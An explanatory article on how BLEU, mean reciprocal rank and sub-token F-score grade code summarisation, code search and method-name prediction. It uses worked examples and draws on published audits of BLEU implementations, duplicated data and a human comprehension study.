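# What BLEU, MRR and sub-token F-score miss when they grade code comments, code search and method names

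## The three tasks and how their scores are computed

Code summarisation, code search and method-name prediction all connect source code with the words people use to describe it. A code summariser writes a short comment saying what a piece of code does. A code search engine takes a request in plain English and ranks code snippets by how well they answer it. A name predictor takes the body of a method (Java's term for a function) and proposes a name. Researchers usually grade all three automatically, by comparing the output with the comment, snippet or name that already exists in real software.

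One small Java method can serve for all of them:

```java
/** returns true if the list is empty */
boolean isEmpty(List<String> items) {
    return items.size() == 0;
}
```

For summarisation, the input is the code without its comment, and the comment is the answer. For search, the input is a query such as "check if a list is empty", and a good engine ranks `isEmpty` near the top of a long list of candidates. For name prediction, the input is the body, `return items.size() == 0;`, and the answer is `isEmpty`. Allamanis, Peng and Sutton (2016), in *A Convolutional Attention Network for Extreme Summarization of Source Code*, treated a method's name as a very short summary of it. In their data, the code averaged 72 tokens and the name averaged three sub-tokens, which are the words inside an identifier. For example, `isEmpty` has two sub-tokens, "is" and "empty".

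### Why existing software supplies the answers

The programmer who wrote the method above also supplied one answer for each task, free for researchers to use, and public repositories hold millions more such methods. For *CodeSearchNet Challenge* (2019), Husain, Wu and colleagues collected about six million functions in six programming languages, about two million of them with documentation. They paired each documented function with its documentation and used that text in place of a search query, because expert labels on that scale were "economically infeasible". They also recruited volunteers for a separate, much smaller test, which produced 4,026 judgements.

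The same practical reasons favor automatic scoring for name prediction. In *code2vec*, Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018) tested their model on 413,915 methods. They wrote that they would ideally have evaluated the results by hand, but that manual evaluation is very hard to scale. A script can score that many names quickly, and it will return the same score when someone reruns it later or on another machine.

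Fast scoring also matters because researchers use the scores to tune their models as well as to evaluate them, so the tuning ignores anything the scores don't measure. Alon and colleagues tuned their settings to maximise sub-token F-score on a validation set, and Allamanis and colleagues did much the same.

The weak point of these scores is the reference answer. It is a single comment or name where a dozen might do, and nobody has checked that it is right. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) justifies automatic summarisation partly by the number of programs whose comments are missing, outdated or mismatched with the code. Yet summarisers are trained and graded on comments from the same kind of source.

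### BLEU

BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) comes from machine translation. Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published it in 2002 as an inexpensive substitute for human judges of translated text. *Code to Comment "Translation"* (Gros, Sezhiyan and colleagues, 2020) recounts the analogy that brought it to code comments. A comment restates code in another language, and open-source projects offer huge numbers of code-comment pairs, so the methods that learn to turn German into English might also learn to turn Java into English. Researchers who adopted the translation models also adopted BLEU to score them.

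The calculation rests on n-grams, runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

pₙ = (n-grams of the output that match the reference) ÷ (all n-grams of the output)

The matches are "clipped", meaning that each n-gram in the reference can match only once. The output "the the the the" therefore has a 1-gram precision of 1/4 against a reference that contains "the" once. Without clipping, its precision would be perfect against any reference containing "the".

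BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference. For a shorter output it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the output. The rest of the formula measures only precision, so without this penalty a system could score well by writing two words that are likely to match and leaving out the rest.

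The table grades three possible outputs against the reference "returns true if the list is empty". The last column uses a common form of smoothing that adds 1 to the numerator and denominator of pₙ for n ≥ 2.

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU | BLEU, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| returns true if the list is not empty | 7/8 | 5/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| returns true if the | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
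| checks whether the collection has no elements | 1/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0/4 | 1 | 0 | 0.16 |

The top output is the opposite of the truth but has by far the best score. Its extra word, "not", causes one mismatch among single words and two among the runs of each greater length, and everything else matches. The bottom output is correct but shares only the word "the" with the reference. The middle output is an uninformative fragment, yet its smoothed score is about three times that of the correct comment. Shi and colleagues reproduce a Google guide to interpreting BLEU scores for translations on the 0-to-100 scale. Under that guide, the false comment falls in the top band, "quality often better than human", and the correct one, even after smoothing, falls in the band labelled "hard to get the gist".

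BLEU has the same flaw in translation, where an inserted "not" would do the same damage to a sentence. Gros and colleagues give a reason to expect more trouble with code comments, which is that very similar pieces of code can need different comments. For example, swapping `+` for `*` and a 0 for a 1 can turn a function that computes a sum into one that computes a factorial. The comments may differ by only one word in an otherwise standard sentence, and BLEU gives that word no more weight than any other.

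BLEU uses a geometric mean, so the whole score is zero if any one of the four precisions is zero. Smoothing exists to prevent this. The problem was rare in the original design because Papineni and colleagues meant BLEU to be computed over a whole test set, adding up the matches and totals from every sentence before dividing. At this corpus level, a single matching 4-gram anywhere keeps p₄ above zero. Much of the work on code comments instead computes BLEU at sentence level, for each comment separately, and averages the results. Comments are short and many share no 4-gram with their reference, so many of the unsmoothed scores are zero. The false comment and the correct one from the table have a corpus-level BLEU of 0.40 when pooled, but their separate unsmoothed scores average 0.35. Researchers also use several smoothing rules, so a BLEU score means little unless the reader knows which implementation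 produced it.

BLEU can also compare an output with several references, and an n-gram counts as a match if any of them contains it. If a second reference described the same method as "checks whether the collection is empty", the correct output in the bottom row would have precisions of 4/7, 3/6, 2/5 and 1/4, and its unsmoothed score would rise from 0 to 0.41. But data sets of comments mined from repositories usually have only one reference per method, so BLEU can't use the feature that would help a good paraphrase most.

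### Mean reciprocal rank and the other search scores

A search engine returns a list, so its score has to reflect where in the list the right answer appears. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) looks at the first correct result for each query and ignores everything below it:

MRR = (1/N) × (1/rank₁ + 1/rank₂ + … + 1/rank_N)

Here N is the number of queries and rankᵢ is the position of the first correct result for query i. If three queries have their first correct results at ranks 1, 2 and 10, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) ÷ 3, or about 0.53. Changes near the top of the list affect MRR most. Moving the first correct result from first place to second lowers a query's score by 0.5, while moving it from tenth to eleventh lowers the score by less than 0.01.

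Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) goes back to the question-answering contest at the 1999 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards agency NIST runs. Systems returned up to five answers to each factual question, and only one had to be right. TREC's slide *Reciprocal Rank* defines the score so that a query with no correct answer in the list gets 0, and there is "no credit for multiple correct answers".

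The usual test for code search treats each query as having exactly one correct answer. Husain and colleagues used a function's documentation as the query and mixed the function with 999 others, which they called distractors. The model had to rank the original function highly. Ranking the 1,000 candidates at random would give an expected MRR of about 0.007, so even a modest score reflects skill at matching documentation to code. But nobody checked whether any of the distractors also satisfied the query.

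Two other scores take account of more than the first hit. Mean average precision (MAP) credits every correct result. For one query with Q correct snippets, the average precision is

AP = (1/Q) × (1/rank₁ + 2/rank₂ + … + Q/rank_Q)

where rankⱼ is now the position of the j-th correct snippet in the list. MAP is the mean of AP over all queries. Say a query has two correct snippets and an engine puts them at ranks 1 and 10. Its reciprocal rank is a perfect 1, but its average precision is (1 + 2/10) ÷ 2, or 0.6. When each query has only one correct snippet, the two measures coincide.

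Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) accounts for degrees of relevance. It needs relevance labels, which are recorded judgements of how well a snippet answers a query. The volunteers who worked with Husain and colleagues graded snippets from 0 (totally irrelevant) to 3 (an exact match). In its simplest form, NDCG divides each result's grade by log₂(rank + 1), adds up the results, and divides this sum by the sum for the best possible ordering. Three results with grades 3, 0 and 2, in that order, give 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. The ideal order, 3, 2, 0, gives 4.26, so the NDCG is 0.94. Swapping the 3 and the 2 in the original order lowers the NDCG to 0.82, but MRR would stay the same if both grades counted as correct.

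Researchers still use MRR to evaluate large language models on code search. In *Are Decoder-Only Large Language Models the Silver Bullet for Code Search?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared CodeGemma, a seven-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned for search, with the older and much smaller UniXcoder. CodeGemma led by 4.8% in MRR on the CodeSearchNet data and by 40.4% in MAP on CoSQA+, a newer benchmark that allows several correct snippets per query. The difference between these leads shows how much the apparent size of an advance depends on the choice of test, but it can't be attributed to the score or the data alone, because both changed.

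### Sub-token F-score

Method names are too short for BLEU to make much sense. A three-word name contains no 4-gram. Allamanis and colleagues thought BLEU would add nothing to a simpler word-overlap score. Alon and colleagues objected more strongly, arguing that BLEU favours short and uninformative predictions. They also rejected plain accuracy, which counts a nearly right name as a complete failure.

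Both groups used the sub-token F-score instead. The scorer splits the predicted name and the real one into sub-tokens, at capital letters or underscores, and ignores case. It then computes

precision = shared sub-tokens ÷ sub-tokens in the predicted name

recall = shared sub-tokens ÷ sub-tokens in the real name

F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The last line is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. *Learning Semantic Program Embeddings with Graph Interval Neural Network* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the score with a method called `computeDiff`. The prediction `computeFileDiff` contains both of the real sub-tokens and one extra, so its recall is 1, its precision 2/3 and its F-score 0.8. The prediction `compute` has a precision of 1 but a recall of 1/2, so its F-score is 0.67.

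Whether 0.8 is a fair score for `computeFileDiff` depends on what the method does. If it compares files, the longer name is arguably better, yet it loses points for the extra information. If it compares two numbers, "File" is a mistake that could mislead a reader. The score is the same in both cases because the formula doesn't take the code into account. `isNotEmpty` would also score 0.8 against `isEmpty`, though it means the opposite. Word order and synonyms cause other problems.

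Small conventions affect the F-score, as they do BLEU. Allamanis and colleagues let their model offer a ranked list of names and reported two scores, one for the top suggestion and one for the best of the first five. The second suits a tool that shows programmers several suggestions, but it can never be lower than the first. An F-score can also be computed either from counts pooled over all names or by averaging the scores of individual names. Alon and colleagues report a precision of 63.1 and a recall of 54.4 for code2vec. The harmonic mean of these is 58.4, which matches their reported F-score, as one would expect if they pooled the counts. For the rival model by Allamanis and colleagues, the same table gives a precision of 47.3, a recall of 29.4 and an F-score of 33.9, but the harmonic mean would be 36.3. That F-score looks like an average over individual names. The gap between the two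 models is far too large for this difference to change which one scores higher, but it could in a closer comparison.

### Ordering systems and grading single outputs

Researchers use these scores to rank systems and to grade single outputs, two uses that are easy to confuse. A research group choosing between models needs a ranking, such as which of two summarisers is better over a few thousand methods. Deciding whether a programming tool should show or suppress a comment requires judging whether that particular comment is good for its method. Filtering training data by score also requires grading each output.

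A score can be poor at grading individual comments and still rank systems correctly. Suppose two summarisers paraphrase about equally often. BLEU will give good paraphrases from both low scores, but these errors will roughly cancel over thousands of comments, and the better system may still get the higher average. The errors may not cancel if the systems paraphrase at different rates. If one summariser always produces the correct paraphrase from the table, and another copies the reference's wording but wrongly inserts "not" half the time, the first averages 0.16 with smoothing and the second about 0.87. A larger test set wouldn't help, because the error favours the second system every time.

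Researchers test how well a score does either job by comparing it with human judgements, usually using a rank correlation, which is a number from −1 to 1 for how similarly two measures order the same items. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of items that both measures put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's rho compares the items' positions in the two orderings instead. A programmer grading the three comments in the BLEU table would probably put the correct one first, the unfinished one second and the false one last. BLEU ranks them in the reverse order, so both correlations are −1. This example uses only three hand-picked comments, so it doesn't show how well BLEU ranks comments in general.

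The meaning of a correlation depends on the items rated and the instructions given to the raters. Shi and colleagues had five annotators score 300 generated comments from 0 to 4, which helps test how well a metric grades single comments. But the annotators were asked to judge similarity in meaning to the reference, so a comment that repeated an outdated reference could still earn full marks. Evidence on how well a metric ranks systems is harder to gather, because each system counts as one item however many comments it writes. Shi and colleagues compared five summarisers, a typical number, which gives only ten pairs. Putting one pair in the wrong order lowers Kendall's tau from 1 to 0.8.

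## Why BLEU scores for code comments are hard to interpret

The published BLEU scores of two neural summarisers, DeepCom (38.17) and Astattgru (19.61), are not directly comparable because they came from different data sets and different formulas. (From here on, BLEU scores are on the 0-to-100 scale.) Astattgru's published score is about half of DeepCom's, but when Shi and colleagues trained both models on the same data, Astattgru scored higher under all six versions of BLEU they used. A reader who sees only the published scores cannot tell that the data sets and formulas differed.

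Gros and colleagues, and later Shi and colleagues, audited the data and scoring behind such figures. The models they examined were mostly small neural networks trained from scratch on pairs of methods and comments. Large language models have since replaced those networks, but the scoring has changed less. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026) reviewed 29 studies that prompted language models to describe code, and found that 22 reported BLEU or another word-overlap score. The studies still used several versions of BLEU, and at least two used TL-CodeSum, a data set in which Shi and colleagues had found many duplicates. Some groups have moved away from BLEU. For example, *TREAT* (2025), a test suite for code models, uses a language model to grade summaries.

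### Several formulas under one name

Gros and colleagues examined four collections of code and comments and found that almost every one came with its own implementation of BLEU. The implementations differ in how they smooth and in whether they pool the counts over the whole test set or average the scores of single comments. To see how much this matters, Gros and colleagues scored the same 5,000 pairs of Java comments with seven versions of BLEU. The versions' labels are theirs, and most refer to the data set or model a version first appeared with.

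| Version | Computed over | Smoothing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-FC | whole set | none | 24.81 |
| SacreBLEU | whole set | exponential | 24.81 |
| BLEU-Moses | whole set | none | 24.6 |
| BLEU-DC | each comment | replaces only zero precisions | 23.5 |
| BLEU-ncs | each comment | adds 1 for every n | 21.49 |
| BLEU-CN | each comment | adds 1 for n ≥ 2 | 21.34 |
| BLEU-M2 | each comment | adds 1, in another implementation | 21.22 |

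The scores from the different BLEU formulas span 3.6 points. On FunCom2, one of the Java data sets in the audit, the three neural models that Gros and colleagues list scored 18.7, 18.8 and 19.9, a range of 1.2 points. Switching formulas could therefore change a score three times as much as switching from the worst of these models to the best. A human reader might not notice either difference.

BLEU scores also depend on how the text is split into tokens before n-grams are counted. Gros and colleagues give the example of the reference "calls function foo()" and the output "uses function foo()". Splitting only at spaces gives three tokens in each text, and the two texts share one run of two tokens and nothing longer. Splitting off the brackets as well gives five tokens in each: the verb, "function", "foo", "(" and ")". The texts then share three runs of two, two runs of three and one run of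 four, mostly because of the punctuation. This raises the unsmoothed BLEU score of the same comment from 0 to 67. Among the smoothed versions, BLEU-M2 rises by more than 15 points and BLEU-DC by nearly 40.

Shi and colleagues carried the comparison over to the output of real models. They trained five summarisers on TL-CodeSum, a set of 87,136 Java methods with comments, and scored the results with six versions of BLEU. Four of the six appear below. (CodeNN and DeepCom are here the names of models. Each is also the name of a data set.)

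| Model | BLEU-DM | BLEU-DC | BLEU-CN | BLEU-FC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rencos | 58.64 | 47.78 | 46.75 | 41.01 |
| NCS | 57.08 | 45.97 | 45.19 | 36.89 |
| CodeNN | 51.98 | 36.50 | 33.07 | 26.04 |
| Astattgru | 50.87 | 35.77 | 31.98 | 27.11 |
| DeepCom | 40.18 | 24.46 | 21.18 | 12.14 |

DeepCom's score in the first column is more than three times its score in the last, but the order of the models hardly changes. Only CodeNN and Astattgru, which are close under every version, swap places, and only under BLEU-FC. Shi and colleagues correctly conclude that the ranking of models is inconsistent across versions, but the inconsistency was small for these five. If a paper runs all its models itself and scores them with one program, another version would probably rank them in much the same order, unless their scores are close. The serious errors come from comparing scores across papers. Shi and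 colleagues found studies that compared their own scores with a rival's score copied from an earlier paper, although the two had used different implementations.

The very high figures under BLEU-DM come from a programming error. This version used an old release of NLTK, a popular Python package for processing language, which was supposed to compute BLEU without smoothing. If any of the four precisions was zero, the old release left it out and averaged the others. A comment with no matching 4-gram should have scored zero, but was graded on its shorter runs instead. With the error fixed, the same CodeNN comments score 26.32 instead of 51.98. On the scale in the Google guide mentioned earlier, this moves them from "very high quality" to a band where the gist is clear but the grammar has significant errors.

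BLEU-DC had its own faults, and its scores changed between releases of NLTK. The CodeNN comments scored 36.50 in the older releases, 42.39 in version 3.5, and 28.35 in version 3.6. In version 3.5, a precision could exceed 700% if the output was very short. Version 3.6 includes a correction that Shi and colleagues submitted. A reader therefore can't reproduce a paper's score without the release number, even if the paper names its formula and software package.

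Some differences in BLEU arise before scoring, because researchers prepare the code for a model in different ways, for instance by splitting `readFile` into "read" and "file" or putting everything in lower case. Shi and colleagues tried 16 combinations of four such steps, and NCS's score ranged from 11.12 to 13.67. These steps changed the comments themselves, so the better score may well reflect better comments. But researchers who prepared their own model's input carefully and its rivals' carelessly could mistake the difference for an advance in model design.

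### Which version agrees best with human ratings

To choose among the six versions, Shi and colleagues compared each version's scores with their annotators' ratings of how similar the 300 comments were in meaning to the references. BLEU-DC agreed best with the ratings. For single comments, it had a Kendall's tau of 0.54 and a Spearman's rho of 0.75. BLEU-CN had a tau of 0.47 and a rho of 0.66, and the versions without smoothing had a tau of 0.32 and a rho of 0.68. Smoothing therefore improved agreement as measured by tau, but only BLEU-DC had a higher rho than the unsmoothed versions.

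They also drew thousands of random groups from the 300 comments and compared each group's BLEU with its average rating. For groups of 100, BLEU-DC had a tau of 0.65 and a rho of 0.84. The other versions that average over single comments had taus of 0.58 to 0.61. BLEU-FC, which pools the counts, had a tau of only 0.37 and a rho of 0.54.

That result is odd because BLEU was designed to pool its counts. It also conflicts with a review by the linguist Ehud Reiter, which found that only corpus-level BLEU correlated with human judgements. *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization* (2022) cites that review. The design of Shi and colleagues' test may explain part of the conflict. They averaged the human scores of the comments in each group, so each comment counted equally. Sentence-level BLEU does the same, while corpus-level BLEU gives long comments more weight. The groups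 were also random, heavily overlapping mixtures from one small pool, and they may differ from one another in other ways than real summarisers do. The result is better evidence for using BLEU-DC on single comments than for using it to rank systems.

Shi and colleagues made this comparison after correcting the code, so the version of BLEU-DC that agreed best with the raters uses a different formula from the one in earlier papers. Its agreement with the raters therefore doesn't show that the scores in those papers are reliable.

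### Stock phrases

Gros and colleagues compared code comments with WMT19, a collection of German and English news text that researchers use to train translation systems. Single words were distributed in much the same way in both, but three-word sequences were far more repetitive in the comments, where phrases such as "returns true if", "creates a new" and "factory method for" recur often.

Gros and colleagues tested how these phrases affect BLEU by replacing the most frequent three-word sequences in the reference texts, up to the top 100, with random tokens. The score generally fell further for the comments than for the news. When they replaced frequent single words instead, the score usually fell further for the news. A summariser that has learned a few set phrases can therefore get a good part of the available score even if its output reflects little of what the code does.

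The list example from the previous section shows how this can happen. The reference is "returns true if the list is empty". The output "returns true if the file exists" describes the wrong object and the wrong property, but it gets an unsmoothed BLEU of 43 because its first four words match the reference. The correct paraphrase, "checks whether the collection has no elements", got an unsmoothed score of 0.

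A comment on a method that returns true or false probably should begin with "returns true if", and a model that has learned this has learned something useful, so the phrase deserves some credit. But BLEU gives it too much. The opening is easy to predict, while the words that distinguish one such method from another come at the end and make up a minority of the n-grams.

Large language models have also learned these phrases, but their output doesn't always follow the expected form. *Transformer-Assisted LLM-Based Source Code Summarisation* (2026) tested four of them and found that asking for a shorter response raised every score for every model. BLEU can't show whether the shorter summaries were better or just closer in length to the references.

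Similar German sentences usually have similar English translations, and a neural network can exploit this regularity. Gros and colleagues also tested whether code and comments behave the same way. They drew 10,000 random pairs of examples from each data set. For each pair, they used BLEU to measure how similar the two inputs were and how similar the two outputs were, then correlated the two measurements. Spearman's rho was 0.70 for German and English, but between 0.01 and 0.15 for the code-comment data sets.

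This contrast depends on a filter that removed every pair whose inputs or outputs had practically no overlap, including about three quarters of the German-English pairs. With all pairs included, the German-English correlation drops to 0.02, lower than for most of the code data. The filter is reasonable for studying degrees of similarity, but it also discards cases in which similar inputs had dissimilar outputs.

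BLEU also measures the similarity of code poorly. *CrystalBLEU*, which introduces a variant of the score for comparing programs, points out that unrelated code may share many n-grams because of the language's syntax and conventions. Two unrelated Java methods can score as similar because both are full of brackets and semicolons. Some of the weak correlation may come from this noise, but the experiment can't show how much.

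### Copying the nearest comment

If code and comments have no smooth relationship for a network to learn, a model might do as well by memorising examples. Gros and colleagues tried the crudest form of memorisation. They loaded the training methods into Solr, a free search engine, with its default settings. For each test method, they searched for the most similar training method and returned its comment unchanged. A copied comment can fit the new method only by luck or because the two methods do nearly the same thing.

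The table compares this baseline with the best neural model that Gros and colleagues list for each data set. Each row uses a single version of BLEU, so scores can be compared within a row but not across rows.

| Data set | Copied comment | Neural model | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocString1 (Python) | 27.6 | 14.0 | BLEU-Moses |
| DeepCom1 (Java) | 45.6 | 44.6 | BLEU-ncs |
| DocString2 (Python) | 32.7 | 32.5 | BLEU-ncs |
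| FunCom1 (Java) | 18.1 | 19.6 | BLEU-FC |
| FunCom2 (Java) | 18.2 | 19.9 | BLEU-FC |
| DeepCom2f (Java) | 32.7 | 38.2 | BLEU-DC |
| CodeNN (C#) | 7.6 | 20.4 | BLEU-CN |
| WMT19 (German to English) | 2.2 | 42.7 | SacreBLEU |

Copying beat a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on DeepCom1. It did very badly on the CodeNN data and was nearly useless for translation. Gros and colleagues suggest that these differences come from how much the data repeats itself. The CodeNN examples come from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site whose users discourage repeated questions, and people assembled the WMT19 translation data by hand. The other collections come from public repositories, where programmers copy freely.

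This also explains why copying comments from similar code worked well, even though random pairs of methods showed almost no link between similar code and similar comments. A random pair rarely consists of two copies of the same method, whereas a search engine is designed to find such copies.

Copied wording can earn a higher BLEU score even when it makes a worse sentence. *Tram* (2023) describes a summariser that can use retrieved examples, its own generation, or a mixture. For the reference "start a source file within a compilation unit", pure retrieval produced "start file within a compilation unit unit", which scored 48.78. Pure generation produced the more fluent "start the source file within the unit", which scored 33.17. The retrieved version preserved the term "compilation unit", which a programmer might value, but the score does not show that the sentence is garbled.

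A test should show how a model handles code it hasn't seen, but if the same method is in both the training set and the test set, the model can recall its comment instead of working it out. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, measured the effect of duplicates on several tasks. He counted two files as near-duplicates if they shared most of their names and literal values. For a model that wrote documentation for Python functions, BLEU was 13.86 with duplicates of training examples in the test set and 12.32 without them. Only about 9% of that data set was duplicates, compared with 31.5% of a later version of the same collection.

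Duplication is heavier in TL-CodeSum, and it inflates BLEU scores. When Shi and colleagues removed the duplicated methods from the test set, reducing it from 8,714 methods to 6,449, CodeNN's BLEU-FC score fell from 26.04 to 8.90, and that of Rencos, the best model, fell from 41.01 to 22.98. Their averages of BLEU-CN scores for single comments imply that CodeNN averaged about 83 on the removed methods and 16 on the rest, while Rencos averaged about 95 and 30. Scores as high as 83 and 95 mean that the models recalled comments almost word for word, so the average for the whole test set doesn't describe either the duplicated methods or the others well. DeepCom1 may have the same problem, since it has exactly as many pairs as TL-CodeSum's training set (69,708) and both come from a little over 9,700 Java projects.

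Duplicates can distort comparisons between models as well as inflate their scores. In an experiment on code completion, Allamanis enlarged a network and found that it gained more from duplicates as it grew. A bigger model can thus appear to understand code better when it has only memorised more of it. Rencos, which looks up similar code, gained the most when Shi and colleagues added training examples to the test set. Test items can also appear in the training data of language models trained on public repositories, though the share varies widely between benchmarks. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) found that one model's training data contained an average of 4.8% of the test items from Python benchmarks, but all of the items from one benchmark.

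Copying is a normal part of programming, so a tool that recognises a copied method and supplies its comment is arguably useful. Allamanis accepts this for some uses and argues that test sets should match the code a tool will be used on in practice. Shi and colleagues recommend testing at several levels of duplication. Both positions are sensible, but on copied methods a neural summariser should be compared with a search engine, which takes far less work to build. Allamanis therefore advises researchers to include a simple look-up method among their baselines. If it scores suspiciously well, the data probably contain duplicates.

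Deleting exact copies doesn't make the test set independent of the training set. Shi and colleagues took the Java part of CodeSearchNet, which had already been stripped of duplicates, and split it into training and test sets in three ways. NCS scored 25.17 BLEU when they assigned methods at random, 17.96 when they kept all the methods of a class together, and 6.66 when they kept whole projects together. The training sets were almost the same size each time. Programmers on one project reuse names, patterns and phrasing, so a model that has seen some of a project's comments can predict the others more easily. The five models ranked in broadly the same order under each split, so the choice of split affected what the scores mean more than it affected the ranking.

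### What a score of 20 is worth

Gros and colleagues measured how much the comments of neighbouring methods resemble each other. They took the 1,000 largest projects on GitHub and drew 5,000 random pairs of methods from each of three "affinity groups": methods from different projects, from the same project, and from the same class. They computed BLEU-M2 for each pair, treating one programmer's comment as the output and the other as the reference. They first removed methods that only read or set a value, and kept only one of any methods in a class that shared a name, because such methods often have nearly identical comments.

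Comments from different projects had an average BLEU score of about 3 when compared with each other, and comments from the same project scored a few points more. Comments from the same class averaged about 22, which is close to the best published scores on some data sets.

Two methods in the same class usually do different things, so a comment written for one is normally wrong for the other, but it can still get a high BLEU score. For example, a list class might contain `isEmpty` and `isFull`, and "returns true if the list is full" scores 81 against "returns true if the list is empty". A model with a BLEU of 20 might be writing rough but helpful descriptions, or its output might be no closer to the reference than the comment on another method in the same class.

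Gros and colleagues caution that a score of 20 on FunCom isn't strictly equivalent to a 20 on their pairs, because their pairs come from a fresh sample of projects and the published scores come from other data with other filters. They present the method as a check that the makers of a new data set could run on their own data. Most existing data sets can't be checked this way because they no longer record which class a method came from.

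The same exercise gives a rough idea of how high a good comment could be expected to score. Gros and colleagues compared human-written descriptions of 40 pairs of functions that were supposed to be equivalent. The functions in each pair came from different software libraries that do the same job, such as two rival testing tools. The average BLEU score was about 32, only about 10 points higher than for descriptions of different methods in one class. The figure is imprecise because the sample is small, a machine-learning system chose the matches, and the descriptions were shorter than the comments in the other groups.

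If the estimate is even roughly right, though, two people who independently describe the same behaviour would rarely reach 45, the score that both the Transformer and the copied comments get on DeepCom1. Scores that high more likely come from repeating wording in the training data than from better analysis of the code. The best German-English translation systems scored in the low 40s, but a source sentence constrains the wording of its translation much more tightly than code constrains the wording of a comment.

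### What a standard scorer would fix

Machine translation researchers also used different versions of BLEU. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored the output of one translation system with several common ways of preparing the text and found differences of up to 1.8 points. As a remedy, he released SacreBLEU, a program that downloads the standard test sets, does its own tokenisation, and prints a short string recording the settings. Users never handle the reference translations, so they can't alter them by accident. *TensorBLEU* (2025) calls SacreBLEU the gold standard for published scores and credits it with making them comparable and reproducible.

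For code comments, a tool like this would prevent most of the confusion over formulas, including the NLTK errors, if researchers used it properly. Translation researchers didn't always do so. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that researchers were still copying scores from one another in 2020, and that many who used SacreBLEU left out the string that makes its scores comparable.

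Tokenisation would also remain a choice. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) deals with glosses, which are written labels for signs and contain many digits, asterisks and dollar signs. The same output scored 25.61 with SacreBLEU's default tokeniser and 10.18 with it switched off. The same choice arises for comments that mention `foo()` or `java.util.List`, and a community would have to agree on how to tokenise them before its scores could be compared.

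The field could also standardize on the wrong formula. By default, SacreBLEU pools its counts over the whole test set, and on the 5,000 Java pairs it gave exactly the same score as BLEU-FC, the version that agreed least with human ratings of groups of comments in the study by Shi and colleagues. Given the doubts about how they formed those groups, this isn't a strong reason to reject SacreBLEU, but researchers should check how well it agrees with human ratings before the field adopts it.

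Post examined only how people report BLEU and set aside how well it approximates human judgement. His program records how many references a test uses, but it can't supply a second one. In his data, adding a second human translation as a reference raised one English-Finnish system's score from 22.04 to 25.25, with no change to the system. Whichever program computes the score, most collections of code comments have only one reference to match, and that reference is full of stock phrases.

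On DeepCom1, Gros and colleagues used the same version of BLEU to score the Transformer and the comments copied by a search engine, so a difference in formulas can't explain why the search engine scored one point higher. Rescoring both with SacreBLEU would make the result easier to reproduce, but it would leave the duplicated methods in the test set.

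## A test of whether comments help programmers understand code

A comment is supposed to help someone understand the code. Researchers can measure this directly by showing programmers the same method with different comments, asking questions about it, and grading the answers. *A Human Study of Comprehension and Code Summarization* (Stapleton, Gambhir et al., 2020) did this with 45 students and professional developers. Earlier researchers had mostly asked programmers how helpful they thought a generated comment was.

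### The experiment

Of the 45 participants, 35 were undergraduates. The rest were graduate students and developers from a local startup with less than five years' professional experience. Stapleton and colleagues took a collection of 2.1 million Java methods with comments, filtered out the simplest methods, and drew 50 at random from the remainder.

Each participant saw ten of these methods. For each one, the survey software randomly showed either the summary from the original software or a machine-generated one. It also showed summaries of any other methods the code called. Each person therefore worked with both kinds of summary, and each method appeared with both, so differences in the participants' skill and the methods' difficulty should roughly balance out.

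The generator was Astattgru, the neural network from the previous section, which Alexander LeClair and colleagues published in 2019. It takes a method as both a sequence of tokens and a flattened syntax tree, and predicts the summary one word at a time. It was among the best of its day, but its output could be poor. For a method that sorts part of a list, the programmer had written "sorts the specified range of the receiver into ascending numerical order". The network generated "sorts the receiver according to the order of the order by the". The human summaries also varied in quality. For a method that copies the contents of an entry, the human summary was "begin UML doc", while the network correctly described the copying. That correct summary had a BLEU score of 0, and the garbled one about sorting scored 6, which put it in the top half of the data set.

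Participants answered three open questions about each method. Stapleton and colleagues adapted the questions from eight that programmers commonly ask when they change software, such as when a function is called or what effect a change would have. Four graders scored the answers from 1 to 5, using a rubric written for each question, and agreed moderately well (a kappa of 0.655, where 1 is perfect agreement). Participants also rated the summaries from 1 to 5.

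In a second task, participants wrote a missing method for a Java class, and an automatic test suite checked their code. This task produced no significant results, but it suggested that summaries can influence how programmers approach a problem. One class stored a graph in an adjacency matrix, a table showing which points are connected. For one missing method, 75% of the participants with human-written summaries used the matrix, compared with 20% of those with machine-generated summaries, which didn't mention the matrix. These percentages probably represent only a few people, since the 45 participants were spread over three classes and several methods.

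### Slightly better answers with human summaries

| Comparison | Result | p |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer score, human v machine summaries | 3.52 v 3.40 | 0.029 |
| Time per question, human v machine summaries | no significant difference | 0.30 |
| Participants' ratings, human v machine summaries | no significant difference | 0.108 |
| Correlation of rating with answer score | −0.022 | 0.518 |
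| Correlation of BLEU with answer score | 0.140 | 0.0008 |
| Correlation of ROUGE with answer score | 0.151 | 0.0004 |

(The correlations are Spearman's rho. ROUGE is another word-overlap score, designed for summaries of ordinary text.)

Participants' answers scored only 0.12 points higher on a five-point scale with the human summaries than with the machine summaries. Based on the p-value and the number of answers, a random answer from the human-summary group would score higher than one from the machine-summary group about 54% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if the summaries made no difference.

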